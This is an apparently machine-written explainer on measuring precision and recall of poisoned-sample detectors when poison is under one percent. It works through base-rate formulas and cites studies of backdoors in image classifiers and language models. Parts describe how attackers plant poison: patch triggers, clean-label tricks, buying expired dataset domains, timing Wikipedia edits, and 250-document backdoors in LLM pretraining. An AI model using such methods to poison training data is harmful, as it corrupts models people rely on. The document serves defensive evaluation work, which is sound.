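# Precision and recall of poisoned-sample detection at poison rates below one percent

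## What a poisoned-sample detector has to do

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training set so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Each added or altered example is a poisoned sample. Large training sets are vulnerable because their makers gather them automatically or from outside suppliers, and nobody looks at every item. A poisoned-sample detector searches a training set for samples that look poisoned, so that the owner can remove or inspect them.

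The CIFAR-10 training set, used in much of this research, contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each. An attacker could poison it by taking 50 photographs of things other than airplanes, adding a small black-and-white patch to the corner of each, and changing their labels to "airplane". The poison rate (poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set) would then be 0.1%. An unaware owner who trained a classifier on this set would see normal accuracy on new photographs, but the classifier would label a new photograph of a dog or a ship "airplane" if it had the patch in its corner.

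### Backdoors, triggers and labels

The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the patch that sets it off is the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced such backdoors in *BadNets*. One of their examples was a classifier of American street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it bore a particular sticker. They considered a customer who outsources all the training to a dishonest contractor, but an attacker can succeed with much less access. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) installed a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 75 patched and relabelled images in the training set.

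On their account, the model learns the patch because training adjusts a model most strongly on the samples it gets wrong. The model will keep getting a patched frog labeled "airplane" wrong as long as it relies on the frog. Since the patch is always the same and always comes with the same label, the easiest way to fit these samples is to learn that the patch means "airplane".

A backdoor is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In the example, the tester takes 10,000 new photographs, sets aside the 1,000 that show airplanes, since "airplane" is the right answer for those, and patches the other 9,000. If the classifier calls 8,910 of the patched photographs airplanes, the attack success rate is 99%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changes, so an owner who checks only accuracy has no reason to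 suspect a backdoor. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack success rate of 100% when 0.3% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with a patch. Accuracy on clean test images was 93.8%, against 94.1% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

The 50 images have a weakness because their labels are wrong, and a person who opened the file would see a frog labelled as an airplane. Poisoned text can have the same weakness. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech". A clean-label attack removes this weakness by leaving each altered sample's label correct, but adding a patch to real airplanes is not enough to make the attack work. When Tsipras and colleagues tried the equivalent for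 every class of CIFAR-10, the attack passed 50% success on only one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the class patched. The model could already recognise the images by their content, so training did little to make it rely on the patch. The attack worked when they first altered each image slightly, so that its content was hard for a model to recognise but still clear to a person, and then added the patch. Clean-label poison also defeats the simplest detectors, which look for a mismatch between sample and label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts it among the most troublesome threats for this reason.

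Triggers can take forms other than patches. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists faint patterns spread over an image and, in text, particular words, whole sentences and writing styles. A poisoned sample can also work without containing the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes text attacks in which the poisoned sentences share no words with the trigger, yet the trained model still reacts to it. Searching the training set for the trigger phrase would not find these sentences.

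Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. Older examples lower a model's overall accuracy or make it misclassify a few chosen test inputs. With language models, the aim may be to steer the model's opinion of a subject. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Transfer* both without a trigger, so that the bias was always present, and with a passphrase that switched it on. In every case the detector has to find the samples that someone planted, but without a trigger those samples may share no recurring pattern.

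### Scores and thresholds

Qi and colleagues define a detector as two functions applied in sequence. The first takes a sample and its label and measures some characteristic that should differ between poisoned and clean samples. The second uses that measurement to decide whether to flag the sample as poisoned. In the simplest case, the measurement is a single score, where higher means more suspicious, and the detector flags every sample whose score is above a threshold.

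Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set in which they had poisoned 100 of the 50,000 images by the patch-and-relabel method. They scored each image by the classifier's loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the given label. A classifier that was not trained on patched images assigns a low probability to the label "airplane" on a patched frog, so the loss is high. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, far more than the 0.6 expected in a random 300. But the method missed about 80 of the 100 poisoned images, and about 280 of the 300 it flagged were clean, presumably photographs that were hard to classify after so little training.

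Poisoned samples can have high loss under one model and low loss under another. Tsipras and colleagues also tracked the loss in models trained on the poisoned data, this time with clean-label poison. The poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and often much lower, because the model had learned to classify them by the trigger, so a rule that flags high loss would miss them.

The score does not determine the threshold, which people set in different ways. One way is to flag only as many samples as someone can inspect, as with the 300 above. Another is to flag a fixed share of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples for training a language model, and set the anomaly cutoff to flag 2%, the share the experimenters knew to be poisoned. A real defender does not know that share. On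 the 50,000 images, a 2% cutoff would flag 1,000, of which at least 950 would be clean however good the score. A third way, stated by Qi and colleagues, is to catch as many poisoned samples as possible while wrongly flagging no more than a set fraction of the clean ones.

Many detectors for classifiers first identify which class, if any, looks like the attacker's target, and then flag samples only in that class. In the example, a detector that picks the right class would flag none of the 44,950 images that are not labeled "airplane".

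### The four outcomes

Suppose a detector goes through the 50,000 images and flags 540, of which 40 are poisoned. Each image then falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| Clean | 500 false positives | 49,450 true negatives | 49,950 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 500 of 49,950, or about 1%. Precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, is only 40 of 540, or 7.4%. Some papers, including *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.14 here. Image papers often report only recall and the false positive rate, so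 readers have to calculate precision from these and the poison rate.

*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) argues that missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than wrongly flagging a few clean ones, so it accepts somewhat lower precision. The argument is sound within limits, but the paper tested it with 5% to 15% of the data poisoned. The number of clean images for each poisoned one rises from 19 at a 5% poison rate to 999 at 0.1%, where the "few" wrongly flagged images can become several hundred.

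Most training sets that a defender screens may contain no poisoned samples, in which case every flag is a false positive. Qi and colleagues ran eight detectors, including their own, on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and the detectors flagged between 0.8% and 15% of the images, or 400 to 7,500 out of 50,000. A more recent detector, *SCR* (2026), first screens for suspicious classes. It found none in the unpoisoned versions of its three image datasets, so it correctly removed nothing. Checking whether a detector does this requires testing it on unpoisoned data.

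### What a detector has to work with

At minimum, a defender has the raw data, meaning the pixels or text and their labels. Some detectors use only this data. One method that Qi and colleagues compared looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies. For text, a defender can use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each training sample and decides whether it is suspicious.

A defender who has the data can also train a model on it and study how that model treats each sample. Much of the work on images does this through activations, the numbers that a layer of a neural network produces for an input. The network may classify both a real airplane and a patched frog as "airplane" but produce different activations for them, because it responds to wings and sky in the first image and to the patch in the second. If so, the activations of all the images labelled "airplane" fall into two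 clusters, and the detector flags one of them. Two clusters may not form, however, when only 50 of the 5,050 images with that label are poisoned. Qi and colleagues show that the separation becomes harder to see as the poison rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

A third resource is a clean reference set, a small set of samples the defender knows are unpoisoned, such as the 1,024 images in the loss experiment. Qi and colleagues assume between 250 and 2,000 samples for CIFAR-10, which is too few to train an accurate classifier but enough to give a detector examples of normal data. They suggest that defenders take and label the photographs themselves or get them from a trusted source. This is easier for photographs like those in CIFAR-10 than for a web-scale collection of text, so readers of published results should check whether a detector had a clean reference set and how large it was.

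Finally, the defender may have caught a triggered input after deployment, such as a patched photograph that somebody submitted to the classifier. *NNoculation* (2020) uses such inputs to repair the backdoored model. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) also uses them to repair a model while it is running, and in most cases it remained nearly as effective when 10% or 20% of the supposedly triggered inputs were clean. Both methods leave the training set unchanged. A caught input can also help detect poisoned samples by showing the defender which patch to look for, but it is available only after an attack has happened.

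### Poisoned samples and poisoned models

A separate line of research tests whether a whole model has a backdoor. *HalluProbe* (2026), for instance, examines checkpoints, the saved weights of models that take in both images and text, and gives one verdict for each. It also plots accuracy against the poison rate, but this accuracy is the share of poisoned checkpoints that the method recognises. The results can't be compared with those of a sample detector, because they don't show how many poisoned samples a method would find in a dataset or how many clean ones it would flag.

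A detector can correctly pass a model as clean even when its training data contains poisoned samples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained six adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a language model, on data with 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 50 poisoned samples, then tried a set of possible trigger phrases on each. With 25 samples, the most effective phrase set off the backdoor every time. With 5, it did so 2% of the time, the same rate as in the adapter with no poison, and the detector passed the five-sample adapter as clean. That verdict was right about the adapter, since no working backdoor had formed, but the five poisoned samples were still in the data and would count towards a later attempt if the attacker added twenty more. A verdict that a model is poisoned also doesn't identify which samples to remove.

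Defenders can act before, during or after training. Finding the poisoned samples before training can save money, since data-level defences catch an attack before anyone has paid for a training run, as Draganov and colleagues note. It also keeps the model from learning a backdoor that can be hard to remove. After Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored street-sign network to read Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

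A cleaned dataset can also be used to train more than one model. Qi and colleagues used a small network of 11 million parameters to clean ImageNet (1.3 million photographs), then trained a different network of 150 million parameters on the remaining images. All three attacks they tried had a success rate of zero, though at a poison rate of 1%, or about 13,000 images. As in this experiment, "before training" usually means before training the model that people will use. The detector may well train a smaller, backdoored model first and then discard it.

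## Choosing the poison rate to test

A detector that finds most poisoned samples when they make up 5% of the data may find almost none at 0.1%, so a test score is useful only if the tester chooses a suitable poison rate. The lowest rate worth testing is where the attack only just works, and the highest is the most that an attacker could plausibly get into the data. Researchers have estimated both limits for captioned images and text from the web, and nearly all their estimates are below 1%.

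### How few samples an attack needs

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Their main training set was Conceptual Captions, which has about 3 million captioned images from the web. To plant a backdoor, they put a patch on some images and paired each with a caption that mentioned the attacker's target. With 300 such images, or 0.01% of the set, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. They report that earlier clean-label attacks needed to poison about 1%. A second attack, which used no trigger and aimed only to make the model misclassify one particular image, succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs out of 3 million.

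Researchers studying language models had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

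Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

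The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

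These numbers come from backdoors that produce gibberish, one of the simplest behaviours to plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also measured success straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In an appendix, they report that further training removed the backdoors, though they caution that they used fairly small models and only supervised fine-tuning. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a finished assistant may need more than 250 documents, or may have to poison a later stage of training.

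Poison without a trigger can work at similar rates. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. That is about six times the share of training tokens that the 250 documents made up for the 13-billion-parameter model.

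### Whether the count or the share matters

Souly and colleagues found little sign that a larger training set protects its owner by diluting the poison. In a second set of experiments, they continued training a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters with poison that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when they filled a large part of each batch, the group of samples a model processes between two updates. This may be because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates on poison.

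The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned samples that taught it to comply if the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on attack success.

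An earlier result suggests that dilution can weaken an attack that uses close to the minimum number of poisoned samples, though it may have little effect on one that uses a few hundred. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images fixed and varied the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned images, the attack was about equally strong in a set of 50,000 and in one of 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it remained effective until the set reached about a million images, then weakened at 2 and 3 million.

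The evidence for measuring poison by the number of samples rather than their share of the training data is strongest for backdoors. At least one kind of language-model poisoning depends on the share instead, as the section on text detectors explains. The share is the usual measure when the attacker wants to make a model generally worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, with an exponent that depended on model size and training time. They used higher rates than backdoor studies, and they did not test whether the number of poisoned samples or their share determines the loss.

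### How much an attacker could plant

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of poisoning real datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many captioned-image datasets list only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired, so anyone can buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

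By spending $1,000 on domains, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.08% of Conceptual Captions (about 2,600 images) and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older set of about 100,000 photographs of faces. The attacker can't change the captions, but can replace pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 such pictures, or 0.00025% of the set, in a local copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time.

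An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but language-model developers train on snapshots of the site, and an attacker can predict when a snapshot will copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% would be more than 1,600 times as much text as the 250 documents.

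These figures show what an attacker could do, but Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done it. One domain in Conceptual Captions had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was a speculator who served advertisements. The price may also have risen since, because six of the ten datasets they first studied adopted their recommended integrity checks, which reveal whether a downloaded picture has changed. Even so, an attacker on the open web could probably plant far more than the minimum. The main reason not to is that larger amounts of poison tend to be easier to detect.

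### The rates in detector papers

Published tests of detectors and other defences mostly use poison rates above 1%, such as the 5% to 15% in the paper on trigger-object pairings, although Qi and colleagues tested 0.3% on CIFAR-10.

The same number of poisoned samples produces different poison rates in training sets of different sizes. For one of its attacks on CLIP models, the defense paper *CleanCLIP* (2023) put a trigger on 1,500 Conceptual Captions images whose captions already contained the word "banana", about 0.05% of the full 3 million. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also used 1,500 poisoned pairs for CLIP, but in a subset of 500,000, so its rate was 0.3%. Using the smaller training set saves computing time but raises the poison rate sixfold.

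*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sets the rate at 1% for most of its benchmark of attacks on fine-tuned language models. The attacks use no trigger and make a model include a particular word, such as the name of a country, in its answers on one type of task. At this rate, there were 10 poisoned samples beside 1,000 benign ones, and the best attack on each model succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models. The percentage is high by the standards of this section, but few attackers would find it hard to plant ten samples.

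The clearest evidence that the choice of poison rate affects published scores comes from detectors that evaluate whole models. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) aimed to use the lowest poison rate at which each attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10, that rate varied widely with the trigger.

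| Trigger | Poison rate | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.1% | 50 | 99.9% |
| Faint chessboard pattern over the whole image | 0.5% | 250 | 99.9% |
| One altered pixel | 0.5% | 250 | 91.3% |
| Small patch, partly transparent | 5% | 2,500 | 96.9% |
| Slight warping of the image | 5% | 2,500 | 84.5% |
| Clean-label attack | 5% | 2,500 | 88.5% |

The 99.9% success rate suggests that fewer than 50 patched images would have been enough. The warping attack succeeded less than 90% of the time even with 2,500 images. Testing at 0.1% is therefore realistic for a patch, but with warped images the detector could be searching for poison that had installed no working backdoor.

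At these rates the detectors did much worse than in the papers that introduced them. UNICORN, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, had a published accuracy of 95% against patches at a 5% poison rate, but Yang and colleagues measured 54% at 0.1%. The two figures come from different experiments, so the rate may not explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues also raised the rate of four attacks to 10%, which gives a cleaner comparison. Their best detector recognised 76% of the models with the clean-label backdoor at a 5% rate and all of them at 10%. For a trigger that reduces the number of colours in an image, its accuracy rose from 36% at a 1% rate to 88% at 10%. Each figure is based on only ten backdoored models, with five runs on each, and measures detection of backdoored models rather than poisoned samples.

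### Why the same rate can be hard or easy

The relevant poison rate for detectors that search one class at a time is the within-class rate, the share of samples with the target label that are poisoned. It can differ greatly from the overall poison rate.

Suppose a training set has N samples, and a share q of them belongs to the target class. The attacker takes pN samples from other classes, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target. The total stays at N. The target label is now on qN clean samples and pN poisoned ones, so

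within-class rate = pN / (pN + qN) = p / (p + q).

In the CIFAR-10 example, p is 0.1% and q is 10%, which gives a poisoned share of 0.99%, or 50 poisoned images among 5,050. With a thousand equal classes, q is 0.1%, and the same poison rate gives a share of 50%. The table shows the formula's results for four image datasets, all at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images | Clean images in an average class | Within-class rate |
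|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 39 | 912 | 4% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 50% |

A detector that splits the activations of one class into two clusters has a far easier task in the last row, where the clean and poisoned groups are equal in size, than in the first. An owner who knew only the target class and discarded the whole class would have a precision of 50% on ImageNet, but 1% on CIFAR-10. An attacker would have to poison 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 set to reach a within-class rate of 50%.

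Even a low poison rate can make poisoned images the majority of the target class, where they are usually the minority. Qi and colleagues used a 1% rate on ImageNet. If an attack at that rate relabels images into a single class, the poisoned images make up 91% of that class. A detector that assumes the smaller group is poisoned would then flag the clean images.

The poison rate that produces a chosen within-class rate w is p = wq / (1 − w). Matching the CIFAR-10 example's within-class rate of 1% on ImageNet takes a poison rate of only 0.001%, or 13 images. That may well be too few to install a backdoor, since Yang and colleagues used 200 patched images on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet with 20,000 images.

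The formula changes slightly if the attacker adds new samples instead of relabelling existing ones, but the difference is negligible at low rates. It changes more for a clean-label attack, where the poisoned samples come from the target class itself and the within-class rate is p / q. The clean-label attack in the earlier table, at 5% of CIFAR-10, altered half of the target class. On ImageNet, a clean-label attack on one class can't exceed a poison rate of about 0.1%, because at that rate it has altered every image in the class.

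Text for language models has no classes, but samples fall into groups by topic or task, so the same problem arises. In PoisonForge, the 1,000 benign samples come from 20 tasks that don't include the target task, so the ten poisoned samples are the only examples of their task in the training set. A detector that grouped samples by task could isolate all ten without recognising anything wrong with the answers. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, every poisoned harmful request had a clean counterpart that the model was to refuse, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned. A harder and more realistic test would include many clean samples on the same subject as the poison.

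### Choosing the rates

Testers should start with a number of poisoned samples. To find it, they can choose an attack, train models with different amounts of poison, and take the smallest number that gives a success rate worth worrying about, such as 90%. They should then test the detector with that number, about three times as many, and about ten times as many. The larger amounts represent an attacker who can't observe training and plants extra samples to be safe. The table gives starting points for attacks like those above.

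| Training data | Poisoned samples | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch and changed labels | 50, 150, 500 | 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% |
| ImageNet, patch and changed labels | 130, 390, 1,300 | 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1% |
| 3 million captioned images | 300, 900, 3,000 | 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1% |
| 10,000 samples for fine-tuning a language model | 10, 30, 100 | 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% |
| 260 billion tokens of pretraining text | 250, 750, 2,500 documents | 0.00016%, 0.0005%, 0.0016% of tokens |

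Some rows have stronger evidence than others. The numbers for CIFAR-10, captioned images and pretraining text are based on attacks that worked on the same kinds of dataset. The ImageNet row starts at a within-class rate of 9%, and the tester has to check that 130 images are enough to install a backdoor. The ten samples for fine-tuning come from PoisonForge, where the training set was a tenth of this size, so the tester has to check that number too. Subtler triggers need more poisoned samples in every row, as the warped images did on CIFAR-10.

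If the test training set is smaller than the one the detector will screen, the tester should keep the number of poisoned samples fixed and add clean data in steps. Reducing the number of poisoned samples in proportion would preserve the poison rate but could leave too few for a working backdoor. For the same reason, the tester should report the number of poisoned samples, the poison rate and, if the data has classes, the within-class rate.

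## Calculating precision and recall when poison is rare

In the first section's example, only 7.4% of the 540 flagged images were poisoned, because the set held 999 clean images for every poisoned one. A formula gives the precision at any other poison rate.

### The precision formula

Suppose a training set has N samples and a poison rate of p. It contains pN poisoned samples, and a detector with a true positive rate of TPR (another name for recall) flags TPR·pN of them. It also contains (1 − p)N clean samples, and a detector with a false positive rate of FPR flags FPR·(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the flagged poisoned samples by all the flagged samples gives the precision, and N cancels:

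precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

The table applies this to a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, on a training set of a million samples.

| Poison rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

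The detector is equally good in every row. It flags nearly the same number of clean samples, but the number of poisoned samples it can find falls tenfold from one row to the next. Once false positives make up most of the flags, precision also falls almost tenfold with each row.

The formula is easier to use in one's head as a ratio of correct to wrong flags:

correct flags / wrong flags = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

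A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate is 95 times as likely to flag a poisoned sample as a clean one. At a poison rate of 0.1%, clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1, so the detector makes 95 correct flags for every 999 wrong ones, a precision of 8.7%. Raising recall to 100% increases precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate increases it to 16%.

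All the rates used to calculate precision have to refer to the same group of samples. A detector that searches only the airplane class of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set looks at 5,050 images, of which 0.99% are poisoned. If it catches 95% of the poisoned images and flags 1% of the real airplanes, or 50 images, its precision is 49%. Over the whole training set, those 50 images amount to a false positive rate of 0.1%, which also gives a precision of 49% when combined with the overall poison rate of 0.1%. Combining the 1% false positive rate from inside the class with the overall poison rate would wrongly give 8.7%.

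### The base-rate argument

Computer security researchers met the same problem in systems that detect network break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, named it after the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is (its base rate) when judging probabilities. His example was a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

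He then imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records, so intrusions account for 2 records in 100,000. Even if the system caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. At the lower false alarm rate, catching 70% of the intrusions instead of all of them reduced the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be.

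The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, also discusses how people respond to alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security. If the same holds for people who inspect training data, a detector with a precision of 8.7% could fail even when it flags the poisoned samples, because the inspector may stop looking carefully. Deleting every flagged sample without inspection avoids this problem but also removes clean data.

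*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting poison in the documents that a language model retrieves to answer a question. In a balanced setting, the method caught 88% of attacks and raised a false alert on 13% of clean retrievals. At those rates, if one retrieval in 1,000 were under attack, 0.7% of the alerts would be correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that false alerts would outnumber true ones if attacks were rare, and recommend the method only as a first screen.

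### The false positive rate a detector needs

A tester who wants a precision of P can solve the formula for the highest false positive rate that allows it:

FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × (1 − P) / P.

The table gives the result for a detector with 95% recall.

| Poison rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.86% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
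| 0.01% | 0.086% | 0.0095% | 0.0011% |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, a detector's false positive rate must be below about 0.095% for at least half of the images it flags to be poisoned, which is a precision of 50%. On CIFAR-10, this means it can wrongly flag at most 47 of the 49,950 clean images. For a precision of 90%, it can wrongly flag at most five.

If the base rate falls tenfold, the false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example for defences against fraudulent calls and messages. When 1% of interactions were attacks, a defence that stopped 90% of attacks and interfered with 1% of honest interactions had a precision of 47.6%. When 0.1% were attacks, it had to interfere with 0.1% of honest interactions to reach a precision of 47.4%.

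Such low rates make rounding important. A false positive rate reported as "0.1%" could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%. With 95% recall and a poison rate of 0.1%, that range puts precision between 39% and 66%. The test also needs enough clean samples. With only 1,000, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.095% would flag one on average, and a detector ten times better would usually flag none, so the test could easily fail to tell them apart. Counts of flagged clean samples are therefore more useful than percentages, and the section on running a test explains how to put a confidence interval around them.

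### When recall and the false positive rate change

The calculations so far assume that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed while the poison rate changes. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked how well this assumption works on real data from outside machine-learning security. Their detector scanned stock-index futures prices for sudden moves to find when important economic news came out. They used official calendars to check which detections were real.

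The detector was tested on three groups of dates. Precision was 100% on the first group, US Federal Reserve meeting dates that all had a real announcement. It was 91% on first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, and 18.3% on a range of business days, only 10.5% of which had an inflation report. Averaging the first two figures would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third group. The formula predicted 17.7%, using the recall measured on those dates and a false positive rate of 36%. That false positive rate is very poor, but the Federal Reserve dates could not reveal it because they included no false events for the detector to accept.

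A detector's error rates may also change with the poison rate, because many detectors examine a model trained on the poisoned data, and a different amount of poison produces a different model. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that scores each image by how far its activations lie along the direction in which its class varies most. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.934 at a poison rate of 1%, 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. The detector ranked samples better when there was less poison, but these results don't cover rates below 1%, and later sections describe detectors that fail there. For detectors that examine a trained model, the tester has to measure recall and the false positive rate at the poison rate of interest before using the formula. An LLM judge that reads each sample separately, with fixed instructions and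 a fixed threshold, should have about the same error rates at any poison rate.

The false positive rate also depends on which clean samples are in the test. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that search the recorded actions of AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. Chen and colleagues found that the false positive rate rose from 13% to 39% when they chose 17 questions for which several clean documents agreed on the answer, as poisoned documents do. A tester who fills the clean part of a dataset with easy samples will therefore overestimate precision, even with the correct poison rate.

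### Chance performance

Whether a precision of 8.7% is poor depends on what random flagging would achieve. A detector that flags a random share f of the samples flags the same share of poisoned samples as of clean ones, so its recall and false positive rate are both f. Substituting f for both rates in the precision formula gives a precision of p, the poison rate, whatever the value of f.

Some measures don't depend on a single threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way, and the area under it is often called AUPRC. Average precision is a standard estimate of that area. To calculate average precision, a tester ranks all samples from most to least suspicious, calculates the precision at the position of each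 poisoned sample, and averages the results. If the only two poisoned samples are at positions 1 and 10, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/10, and the average precision is 0.6.

| Measure | Value at chance | At a 0.1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall | Equal to the false positive rate | 1% if the detector flags 1% |
| Precision | p | 0.1% |
| Average precision | About p | About 0.001 |
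| F1 | 2pf / (p + f) | 0.0018 if the detector flags 1% |

The detector with 8.7% precision at a 0.1% poison rate is 87 times as precise as flagging samples at random. This ratio of precision to poison rate measures how much the detector has enriched the flagged samples with poison. A high ratio doesn't mean the result is good enough, because an inspector would still find more than ten clean samples among those flagged for each poisoned one.

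Accuracy and the share of unflagged samples that are clean can also be high for a detector that does no better than chance. At this poison rate, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate because it is right about every clean sample. If a detector flags samples at random, the unflagged samples are 99.9% clean, the same as the original dataset. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse, because when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, even if the detector is poor.

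### How a high AUROC can hide low precision

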